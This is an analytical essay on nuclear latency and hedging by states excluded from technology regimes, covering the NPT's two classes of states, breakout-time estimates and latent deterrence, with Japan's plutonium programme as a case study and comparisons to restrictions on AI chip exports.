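# Latent capability and hedging by states excluded from technology regimes

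## Technology regimes and the states they leave out

Latent capability, or latency, is the position of a state that has the materials, equipment and people to make a restricted technology fairly quickly but has not made it. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons, because a country with a large civilian nuclear industry can acquire most of what a bomb requires without deciding to build one. Some governments build or keep such a capability on purpose, to keep the option of going further later, which scholars call hedging. Hedging matters most among states that international rules bar from having the finished technology. One long-standing argument is that the ban itself drives these states to assemble everything short of the finished technology, and people have applied it to artificial intelligence since the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips.

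A technology regime is the set of treaties, supplier agreements and national laws that determine who may have a technology and on what terms. The nuclear regime has the longest record of states living under such restrictions, and it rests on a treaty that divides its members into two classes.

### The 1968 treaty and its two classes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now holds), Britain, France and China. Every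 other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and under Article III they open their peaceful nuclear activities to international inspection. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

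Writers on the treaty often speak of a "grand bargain" but disagree about its terms. The Stimson Center's *India and NPT After 50 Years* (2018) finds it in Articles II and IV, under which states give up any plan to build weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries consider disarmament part of the bargain too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* rejects that reading as fanciful because the treaty's sponsors never traded disarmament for non-proliferation and were willing to mention it only vaguely. The wording partly supports both readings, since Article VI creates a duty to negotiate but sets no deadline. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) also points out that the right to take part in exchanges of nuclear technology does not oblige any party to transfer it. States without weapons therefore made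 a definite promise that inspectors can check, and received two vague promises that are hard to enforce.

Critics call the treaty discriminatory partly for that reason and partly because of the date. India, which tested a device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It has refused, objecting that the treaty splits the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Hamidi, who studies how the treaty shaped its members' interests and identities, observes that the definition freezes one moment in history, and traces the charge of "nuclear apartheid" to this legal distinction. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a new definition, because an amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes all five, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. However, the treaty did not create the inequality. Five states already had the weapons when diplomats drafted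 it, and the alternative to writing that fact into law was to leave all other states free to acquire them.

The disarmament promise has lost credibility. The conference that reviews the treaty every five years or so ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the immediate causes to disputes over Iran in 2026, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant in 2022, and a proposed conference that the United States would not accept in 2015. None of these disputes was about disarmament itself, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the latest failure on the five's resistance to serious disarmament talks.

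### Why the same plant serves power and weapons

Plants that supply fuel for reactors can also supply the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. This complicates any treaty that forbids bombs while encouraging nuclear energy. Two processes can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits readily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of it, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon typically uses around 90. In the usual method, operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through fast-spinning centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones only very slightly, so a plant needs long chains of them. Most of the separating work comes early. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of the heavier uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235.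 At 4 per cent enrichment 24 of them remain, and at 90 per cent there is only one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. By the time uranium is fit for a power station, a plant has done roughly two-thirds of the separating work needed for weapon material, and the same centrifuges can do the rest.

While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the radioactive waste. The plutonium can go back into reactors as fresh fuel, which is the civilian reason for extracting it, or into the core of a bomb.

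Safeguards are the regime's response to this overlap. A state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body whose inspectors check the accounts against what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. Article III requires these checks to cover all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful activities. The checks are meant to detect diversion of material to weapons. They do not limit what a state may build, and the treaty does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state to run an enrichment or reprocessing plant under inspection.

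John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, regards "safeguarded proliferation" as the weak point of the non-proliferation regime. His *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, written soon after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, uses the term for a programme that operates openly and passes its inspections but could turn to weapons production whenever the government chose. Earlier challenges from inside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had come from secret programmes with little or no direct link to declared, inspected ones. Better detection was a sensible remedy for those, but it does much less against a state that hides nothing. Such a state can also leave the treaty legally, since Article X lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Carlson adds that if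 governments come to suspect one another's civilian programmes of keeping a weapons option open, trust in the treaty will suffer.

### What goes into frontier AI

No treaty sorts states into classes for artificial intelligence. A state's access depends on who controls the inputs, some of which are much easier to withhold than others.

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at the time. Developers train one by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough machines can run the model. Training requires thousands of specialised chips, mostly descendants of the graphics processors in gaming computers, working together in data centres. The computing power they supply is called compute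 and is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. Developers also need researchers and engineers to supply the methods, because chips alone produce very little.

Chips are the easiest of these to withhold because they are physical goods, very few companies can make the best ones, and a government can require a licence for each shipment. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote at the end of 2024 that American firms designed and owned the largest share of the world's high-end AI chips, but he expected that advantage to erode in time. A customer who is denied chips can still rent time on machines in another country, so a government that wants to withhold computing power has to watch cloud services as well.

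A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers can cut off a customer at will, as foreign users found in June 2026. Once somebody publishes or steals the weights, no one can recall them, and unlike enriched uranium or any other nuclear material, they can be copied endlessly at no cost. A state that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, gets a finished product, but the download does not give it the ability to train the next one.

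Researchers are even harder to keep from excluded states, because they publish, change jobs and emigrate. A government can forbid its own citizens to work on certain foreign projects, but it cannot do much about what they have already taught others. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists controls on the activity of "U.S. persons" among the available tools, along with licensing for chips, large computing clusters and model weights.

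Like a uranium enrichment plant, a data centre can serve both civilian and military users, such as a hospital system and a military laboratory. But AI has no equivalent of nuclear safeguards. States do not declare their compute to any agency, and no comparable system verifies a foreign buyer's assurance of civilian use.

### Exclusion and denial

Exclusion and denial are easy to run together, and the argument about whether keeping technology from states backfires depends on keeping them apart.

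Exclusion is a regime's lasting assignment of a state to the group that may not have a technology. Denial is a supplier's refusal to provide particular goods, knowledge or access. Denial is one way to enforce exclusion, but either can occur without the other. A non-nuclear-weapon state in good standing is barred from ever having nuclear weapons, yet foreign companies may sell it reactors, fuel and training. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is also the main target of American controls on advanced chips. The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to spend twenty years on its own programme, because exclusion limits which technologies it may ever have, whereas a particular denial may end with the next election in the supplier's country.

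Denial also varies by who imposes it. Article III of the nuclear treaty itself obliges parties to withhold nuclear material and specially designed equipment from non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material comes under safeguards. That rule is legally binding, and the recipient states consented to it when they joined.

Supplier groups coordinate export controls among sellers. The four main ones are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which supplier governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test; the Missile Technology Control Regime; the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Members of each group agree on lists of sensitive items and guidelines for selling them, while buyers outside the group have no vote on the lists that govern their purchases. As SIPRI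 notes, the lists and guidelines are not legally binding, and each member may control additional items.

A government acting alone can impose export controls faster than a group of states can, because it needs nobody else's agreement. The United States openly uses such controls to maintain its lead in strategic technologies as well as to prevent the spread of weapons. Disagreement within the supplier groups gives governments another reason to act alone. Three of the four groups, all except the Australia Group, include Russia and take significant decisions by consensus. SIPRI reported in 2024 that consensus had often been very hard to reach since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had reportedly vetoed new entries on the Wassenaar list, and some governments were looking for other ways to agree on controls.

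Repeated denial by one powerful supplier can come to look like exclusion. Winter-Levy describes a "strategy of control", popular among some American security officials, that would reserve the most advanced AI for a small club of close allies and leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. These countries would not have signed any agreement or received anything in exchange. Opponents of the strategy warn that lost American sales could speed up other countries' work on independent chip industries. They point to Saudi Arabia, which ran into restrictions on American chips, then expanded its ventures with Chinese AI companies and invested $400 million in one of them, Zhipu AI. But Saudi Arabia was changing suppliers, which is much cheaper than building an industry at home, so its example is weak evidence for anything more ambitious.

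### The complaint at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly now regularly takes up the grievance of the left-out states. China has put forward a resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology four times, and it has passed each time, with 78 votes in favour in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, and again in early December 2026. In the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), member states note with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology, especially to developing countries, and attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. The Chinese Foreign Ministry presents the resolution as part of an effort to build a "non-discriminatory" order for export controls, a term long used in disputes over the NPT. After the latest vote, the ministry's spokesman tied it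 to AI and condemned an "iron curtain" of technology, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 4, 2026* (2026).

Western governments dispute the factual claim. According to the United Nations' record, the European Union's representative told a UN committee that the Secretary-General's report on the subject had found no evidence of "excessive or undue" controls. Other states have cited studies in which countries that adopt export controls also trade more in high technology. That correlation proves little, since a country with a large trade in sensitive goods has more reason to adopt controls. SIPRI judged in 2024 that restrictions by suppliers are one obstacle among many, and that sanctions often matter more than export controls.

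SIPRI pointed out in 2026 that China objects to other countries' export controls while building up its own and using them to retaliate and coerce. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials used in electronics and weapons, to the United States. In January 2026, in a dispute over Taiwan, it banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, and its commerce ministry justified measures against Japan as a way to curb "remilitarization" and the possession of nuclear weapons. Some of China's rules also cover goods that foreign companies re-export, a practice for which it had long criticised the United States. Chinese officials see no contradiction because they say the controls protect national security. The inconsistency hurts China's credibility more than it weakens its complaint, which about a hundred other governments have supported for their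 own reasons.

In committee in 2024, states voted separately on the paragraph about undue restrictions and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. None of the five countries whose histories dominate the study of nuclear latency voted for it. Japan, Argentina and India voted against it, while Brazil and Iran abstained but supported the resolution as a whole. Argentina and Brazil now belong to the supplier groups, so they voted partly as sellers, and votes in 2024 cannot show why a government acted as it did in 1975. Still, votes expressing resentment of restrictions are evidently a poor guide to which states build latent capability.

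Does excluding states from a dangerous technology lead them to build latent capability, so that the regime spreads what it was designed to contain, or would they have built as much or more without the regime? Are states that cannot buy advanced chips or count on access to frontier models now responding in the same way, by developing their own computing capacity, chip industries and research talent?

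## Latent capability and how it is measured

Judging whether exclusion spreads latent capability requires first deciding which states have it. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014), a report on a workshop in Washington, counts a state as latent if it has many or all of the capabilities that nuclear weapons require. Read loosely, that definition covers most industrial countries. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024), a speech, Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, calls latency the default condition of the nuclear age, since any moderately advanced country could build a bomb if it were determined enough. Ford also treats latency as a continuum, with governments worrying more about a state the closer it is to a weapon and the more they distrust it. Few governments worry about Germany, for example, although it has a stake in the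 enrichment company Urenco.

Being close to a nuclear weapons capability is weak evidence of a country's intentions, because countries can get there for commercial reasons. According to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), some governments are considering their own enrichment plants because an American ban on Russian enriched uranium, due in 2028, could disrupt the fuel market.

### Material, equipment, know-how and delivery

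A state's distance from a usable nuclear weapon depends on its stock of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the enrichment or reprocessing plants it has to make them, its know-how, and its means of delivery, such as missiles or aircraft. People learn much of the know-how only by doing the work.

States rarely advance evenly on all four. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built in the 1980s, but the political scientist Scott Sagan points out in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010) that it still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under inspection in 2002. Belgium ran a reprocessing plant only from 1966 to 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that Belgium might still have beaten Argentina in a race to the bomb in the early 1980s. Foreign governments worried about Argentina, which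 had an active programme, but not about Belgium.

Know-how is also much harder to take away than the rest. An air strike can wreck a plant, and a country can ship its stockpile abroad under a diplomatic agreement, but the engineers keep their knowledge, and a country that built its own plants can usually rebuild them within a few years.

How close a state is to a weapon therefore depends on what it still lacks, and one without enrichment plants is a long way off. Of the eighteen countries that have pursued centrifuges, seven have succeeded. Sagan reproduces figures from an American national laboratory showing that countries took an average of 8 years to get a pilot centrifuge plant working and 14 to produce significant quantities. He warns against applying these averages to newcomers, since export controls have tightened and the figures mix advanced industrial countries with poorer ones.

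A state with enrichment plants and a stock of partly enriched uranium can be very close to a nuclear weapon by one measure and much further away by another. Before the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* put the time Iran would need at zero for enough weapon material, under six months for a crude weapon, and a year or two for weapons on ballistic missiles.

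Estimates for Japan differ even more. Outside observers often say Japan could have nuclear weapons within six months to a year, while an internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years. Sagan attributes the gap to the estimates' different end points. The Japanese officials were planning for a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, to counter North Korea, and they included the time to build a new reactor and expand a reprocessing plant.

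### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from its present position, to reach the threshold at which a regime treats it as having the restricted technology. Published nuclear estimates usually cover only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the practical reasons. Producing the material is arguably the hardest step, and outsiders can estimate how long it would take from the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. The remaining work is easier to hide and harder to quantify.

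"Enough for one bomb" usually means what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable processing losses. The IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common practice of treating these figures as the minimum for a weapon. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors must visit often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would require the chronically underfunded agency to inspect about twice as often.

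Once the quantity is fixed, breakout time is roughly the enrichment work required divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units, and turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 of them. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated breakout times in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He calculated that 9,000 basic centrifuges, each doing one unit of work a year, would need six to seven months. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent would cut that to about three months, and also doubling the number of centrifuges would cut it to four to six weeks.

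The starting stock matters so much because most of the separating work comes early. The share already done is two-thirds in power-station fuel and, according to the Arms Control Association, about nine-tenths at 20 per cent enrichment. The physicist Rob Goldston calculated that about 99 per cent of the work was complete in the stock that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent by May 2025. These shares somewhat overstate the time saved. In Heinonen's example, the enriched stock cuts the wait by only about half, probably because operators also have to rearrange the centrifuges and lose some material. Analysts who make different assumptions about these details can produce estimates for the same plant that differ by months.

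The result leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon and fitting it to a missile or aircraft. American officials estimated in 2022 that Iran would need about a year to finish the weapon alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The usual estimate also assumes that a state would use its declared plants, although the US government has judged Iran more likely to use secret ones.

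Using one bomb as the threshold is also artificial. The Arms Control Association doubts that a government would risk sanctions and war for a single untested weapon. Making several would take more material and time, which would give others a better chance of noticing.

Negotiators still use breakout time because it indicates how much warning they would have. Heinonen divides this warning into the time needed to detect a violation and the time needed to respond. If a state did not try to hide the work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the agency's board could act a week or two later. If the state did try to hide it, laboratory analysis of samples from the site would take at least two months, and a second round another month. A breakout time of three months could then run out before anyone was sure of the violation. The estimate is useful for judging warning time on one known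 route, but it can badly mislead readers about how near a government is to having a weapon, especially if they take it as a forecast of what the government will do.

### Counting the latent states

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its members that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, and that if they had the material, the world would be relying on their good intentions. A year later Greenpeace cited him for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. In 2006 he warned that the world might have another 20 or 30 states able to build nuclear weapons quickly in the future, and several writers reported that these states already existed. Sagan collected these misquotations to show how commentators overcount near-nuclear states.

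Scholars overcounted for a different reason. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study used ten industrial and technical indicators and found 34 states with latent capability. Richard Stoll's update counted 48 for 1992, partly because it assumed that any state could buy uranium. Neither measured whether a state could enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Both treated three years of running a research reactor as a sign of nuclear expertise, and the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions as a sign of expertise in explosives and electronics. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used similar indirect indicators and ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001. North Korea had separated plutonium by then and tested a bomb five years later.

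Sagan argues that these indices come closer to measuring self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually sustain a weapons programme without outside help, than latency, which is how quickly it could get a weapon. This matters for the exclusion argument because some critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had used the inflated counts to argue that it was failing or even contributing to the spread of nuclear capability. If the counts are wrong, they don't support that argument, although it might still be right for other reasons.

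Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, followed Sagan's advice and counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. They searched public records on the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They classed a country as latent if it had at least one such plant in operation, however small. By this rule, 31 countries had latent capability at some point between 1939 and 2012, and 10 of them later built nuclear weapons. The article lists 241 plants, and the released dataset, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253.

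Ten of the 31 countries with these plants built weapons, but that fraction is not the chance that a latent state will arm. A country that makes its own bombs needs these plants, so the states that armed were bound to be on the list. A better comparison uses the 22 countries whose plants served military purposes at least in part, twelve of which had not built a weapon by 2012.

Latent capability has usually spread with a supplier's assistance. Twenty-seven of the 31 countries had a foreign government's help with at least one plant. The number of countries with working plants, including the nuclear-armed ones, has stayed fairly level since the early 1970s, about when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and peaked at 22 in 1987. The record therefore does not show latency spreading steadily under the treaty, though nobody knows what the number would have been without it.

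The coding rule is broad. Algeria and Romania qualify with one plant each, and Yugoslavia qualifies although it could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory. A stricter rule, which two engineers proposed in 2010, counts only non-nuclear-weapon states with large-scale fuel plants. Five states meet it: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. It leaves out South Africa, even though South Africa built nuclear bombs.

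Another engineering study, *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, treats latency as the time a state would need to build a weapon, which analysts can estimate by modelling its possible routes to one. Lower latency therefore means a state is closer to the bomb, the reverse of the ordinary sense. In its analysis, South Korea's latency would fall if the country added either of two reprocessing methods, and especially if it added commercial enrichment. Sagan expected any general measure of latency to prove "a chimera", because two states with the same plants can take very different times to build a weapon, depending on how urgently their leaders want one and how competent their bureaucracies are.

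### Whether latency brings leverage

Excluded states have more reason to stop just short of a weapon if latent capability is useful in itself. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested one possible benefit using data on pairs of countries between 1945 and 2000. With the other factors in their model held at average values, a country with latent capability was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. The result survived when they allowed for active weapons programmes. They call it preliminary and do not claim to have shown causation. Countries that can afford enrichment plants may be harder to coerce for other reasons.

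*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways the ability to build nuclear weapons might protect a state that has none. In what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, a government threatens to build nuclear weapons if others challenge it. General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia made such a threat in 1977, adding that whether his country started producing a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". In deterrence by delayed attack, the government would build a bomb after fighting began and then use it, a possibility any country planning a long war with Japan has to consider. Deterrence by doubt works on an enemy who fears that the state may already have a bomb. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1991, feared this about Saddam Hussein, who had no bomb.

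All of these threats have weaknesses. Because the punishment comes late, an attacker may win the war or destroy the nuclear programme first. Building a bomb would bring sanctions and strain alliances, so others may not believe a government would do it over a minor dispute. The capability may also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

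Fuhrmann concludes that latent deterrence is most likely to work when a state has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its rivals know about, when it is defending something vital, and when it shows enough restraint to persuade them that it will not arm if they leave it alone. Restraint is essential to deterrence by proliferation, because a rival that expects the state to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. But restraint undermines deterrence by doubt, which depends on rivals being unsure whether the state has a bomb.

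Sceptics think this balance is harder to strike than Fuhrmann allows. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that bargaining with latency works best at a "sweet spot", where a state has just become able to produce bomb material. He argues that other states won't believe its threat to build a weapon if it has less capability than this, or its promise not to build one if it has more. Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who thought nuclear weapons themselves kept the peace, called arsenals that exist only as potential "at best a shaky deterrent".

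*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) tests Fuhrmann's theory on Iran, which arguably met all three conditions between 2023 and 2025. In those years Iranian officials first threatened to build nuclear weapons if enemies crossed certain lines. The article finds that until about April 2024 the capability seems to have helped dissuade the United States from responding more forcefully to attacks by Iran's regional allies. The capability did not prevent the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, and the article concludes that the programme provoked them.

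Fuhrmann gives the same conditions as before in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), an interview published that August. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed to meet them, because all three can make bomb material and few foreign observers think they are building a weapon. A defender of the theory could add that Iran did not show enough restraint, since its officials talked openly about a bomb and, according to the June article, it quietly advanced weapons-related work in 2024. That is a fair reply, but the theory is of little use to a government weighing the risk beforehand if observers can decide only after an attack whether a state had shown enough restraint.

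The choice of Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also weakens the evidence. All three are treaty allies of the United States, whose protection could explain why nobody attacks them. A better test is a state that has a determined enemy and no powerful protector. Iran is the most prominent recent example, and it was bombed.

### Strategic latency

Some analysts apply the idea of latency beyond the nuclear field. Participants in the workshop that Pilat reported on described nuclear latency as a special case of "strategic latency", the spread of science and technology with both civilian and military uses that could give its owners a large strategic advantage. Pilat's examples include biotechnology, nanotechnology and advanced manufacturing, where advances may come as a surprise because many people in many places work in these fields.

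Latency is harder to measure in other fields than in nuclear weapons. Analysts can estimate nuclear breakout time because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only certain plants can make, and because they know roughly how much is needed. Most other technologies have no such bottleneck, and for artificial intelligence there is no agreed threshold that would define breakout.

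## Hedging, and the hard case of Japan

Outside analysts can use a state's plants and stockpiles to estimate how close it is to a nuclear weapon. Hedging is harder to establish because it also depends on why the government has them. Japan is the hardest case to classify. It holds far more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons, and its politicians have sometimes said that it could build a bomb. Yet inspectors report no sign that it is diverting material to weapons.

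### Definitions of hedging

Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03) gave the standard definition of hedging, a national strategy that lies between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. A hedging state keeps a workable option to acquire them fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using its own technical capacity. A state that only appears to keep such an option is also hedging, so a government can hedge by encouraging exaggerated rumours about its abilities. Levite wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Part of the answer was that some governments had settled for hedging.

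Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated hedging as one of four ways states seek the bomb. According to Shaw's (2022) review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedging into three types. A state that faces no acute threat practises technical hedging, developing the relevant technology while its position on weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A state that faces an acute threat but has a formal guarantee from a great power practises insurance hedging. It shortens the time it would need to build a weapon in case of a specific event, such as losing its protector. A threatened state without a protector is a hard hedger until its politicians agree to build a weapon, at which point it moves from hedging to pursuing one.

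Sagan is more cautious about reading purpose into nuclear programmes. In *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), a review of the field, Sagan warns that the data on which states started weapons programmes may be inaccurate or incomplete, and concludes that scholars lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to acquiring weapons. A year earlier Sagan had urged them to study how reaching a technical threshold can itself affect a government's decisions about the bomb. If it does, a state can become a hedger without intending to.

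The three scholars therefore look for intent in different places. Levite's definition gives great weight to a state's capacity and the impression it gives others. Narang relies mainly on circumstances, so an analyst who knows a state's enemies and allies can predict its type. Sagan's caution suggests looking for evidence of what particular leaders wanted. Narang's approach works without secret documents, but if applied to every advanced country, it would label some as technical hedgers even though their leaders had never thought seriously about a bomb. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored the possibility. This makes such mislabelling less likely, but it also means the theory does not cover most countries.

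### What would count as evidence

Analysts who suspect a state of hedging look for nuclear capacity beyond its economic needs, secrecy, involvement of the armed forces, revealing statements by officials, and resistance to inspection. Military involvement is the strongest sign, especially work on the explosives that compress a bomb's core, because such work has few civilian uses. Undeclared plants are also strong evidence, since hiding nuclear material breaches safeguards. The other signs are weaker because politicians boast, governments pay for uneconomic plants to protect jobs or secure fuel supplies, and companies keep inspectors away from equipment to protect trade secrets.

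A state that hedges within the rules, through what Carlson calls "safeguarded proliferation", would show few of the strong signs. A clean inspection record is therefore good evidence against a secret weapons programme but only slight evidence against hedging.

Analysts have also made the opposite mistake and seen intent where there was none. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that intelligence agencies and scholars had attributed a desire for nuclear weapons to states that had little or none, without seriously considering other motives for nuclear activity, even activity that looked plainly aimed at a bomb. Levite, by then a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, added that most of these motives fall far short of a determination to get one. Hedging is itself such a motive, so his argument does not show that every state under suspicion lacked interest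 in weapons. But some causes of nuclear activity have nothing to do with weapons. In Japan, these include the government's desire for a secure supply of fuel and somewhere to put its nuclear waste, and local politicians' refusal to give up a project that brings money and jobs.

### How Japan got its plutonium industry

Japan has very little domestic oil, gas or uranium. Its first long-term plan for atomic energy, in 1956, aimed at reprocessing spent fuel at home and using the plutonium in breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. In *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the French research institute Ifri, Albessard (2026) traces the growth of the civilian programme to the oil crises of the 1970s. The commitment to plutonium is older, since construction of the first reprocessing plant began in 1971 at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo.

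Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but took six years to ratify it. According to Samuels and Schoff in *Strategic Asia 2013–14*, Japan ratified the treaty after a long debate and after the United States decided to give it much more freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel.

In 1977 the United States tried to take back some of that latitude. President Jimmy Carter had put off commercial reprocessing at home and wanted other countries to do the same, to keep separated plutonium from spreading. The Tokai plant, which a French company had helped to design, was almost ready to start. The United States had supplied the enriched uranium in Japan's reactor fuel, and the two countries' cooperation agreement gave it a say in whether Japan could reprocess that fuel. Japanese negotiators replied that Japan needed the plutonium because it had so little energy of its own. They also objected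 to unequal treatment, since Washington had no comparable veto over West Germany and its European partners.

The two governments compromised that September. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years, and in return it postponed a plant for making pure plutonium oxide. Japanese engineers later developed a process that mixes the plutonium with uranium, which makes it less convenient for a bomb because a bomb-maker would first have to separate the two.

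An agreement that took effect in 1988 went much further, giving Japan advance American consent for thirty years to reprocess American-supplied fuel and use the plutonium at agreed plants. The United States could suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation rose significantly. The agreement continued automatically in 2018, and either government can end it with six months' notice.

Japan therefore acquired an unusually deep latent capability because other states allowed it to. The treaty excludes Japan from nuclear weapons, but Japan's plutonium plans are twelve years older than the treaty, and foreign suppliers helped carry them out. The one serious American attempt at denial lasted months and ended in a compromise. If Japan is a hedger, exclusion is not necessary for hedging. Even if Japan is not a hedger, it shows that a state can reach the same position without being shut out of the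 technology. South Korea, another American ally, sought similar consent for many years without getting it, and has no reprocessing plant. Carter's pressure may have made Japanese officials more determined to control their own fuel supply, which would support the exclusion argument, but Japan had already built its plant when the pressure began.

### Rokkasho and the plutonium stockpile

Japan is now decommissioning Tokai, which was a small plant. Its successor at Rokkasho, in the north of the main island, is meant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, enough to yield about seven tonnes of plutonium. Construction began in 1993 and the owner expected to finish in 1997, but it has postponed completion more than two dozen times. Jiji Press' *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) gives the current target as the end of fiscal 2026, which is March 2027. Japan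 is not separating any plutonium while Rokkasho remains unopened.

Most of the plutonium Japan owns comes from spent fuel that its power companies sent to Britain and France. At the end of 2025 the total was 44.4 tonnes, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Britain held 21.7 tonnes, France 12.8 and Japan 9.9. The amount in Japan had grown by 1.3 tonnes in a year because a shipment of finished reactor fuel arrived from France.

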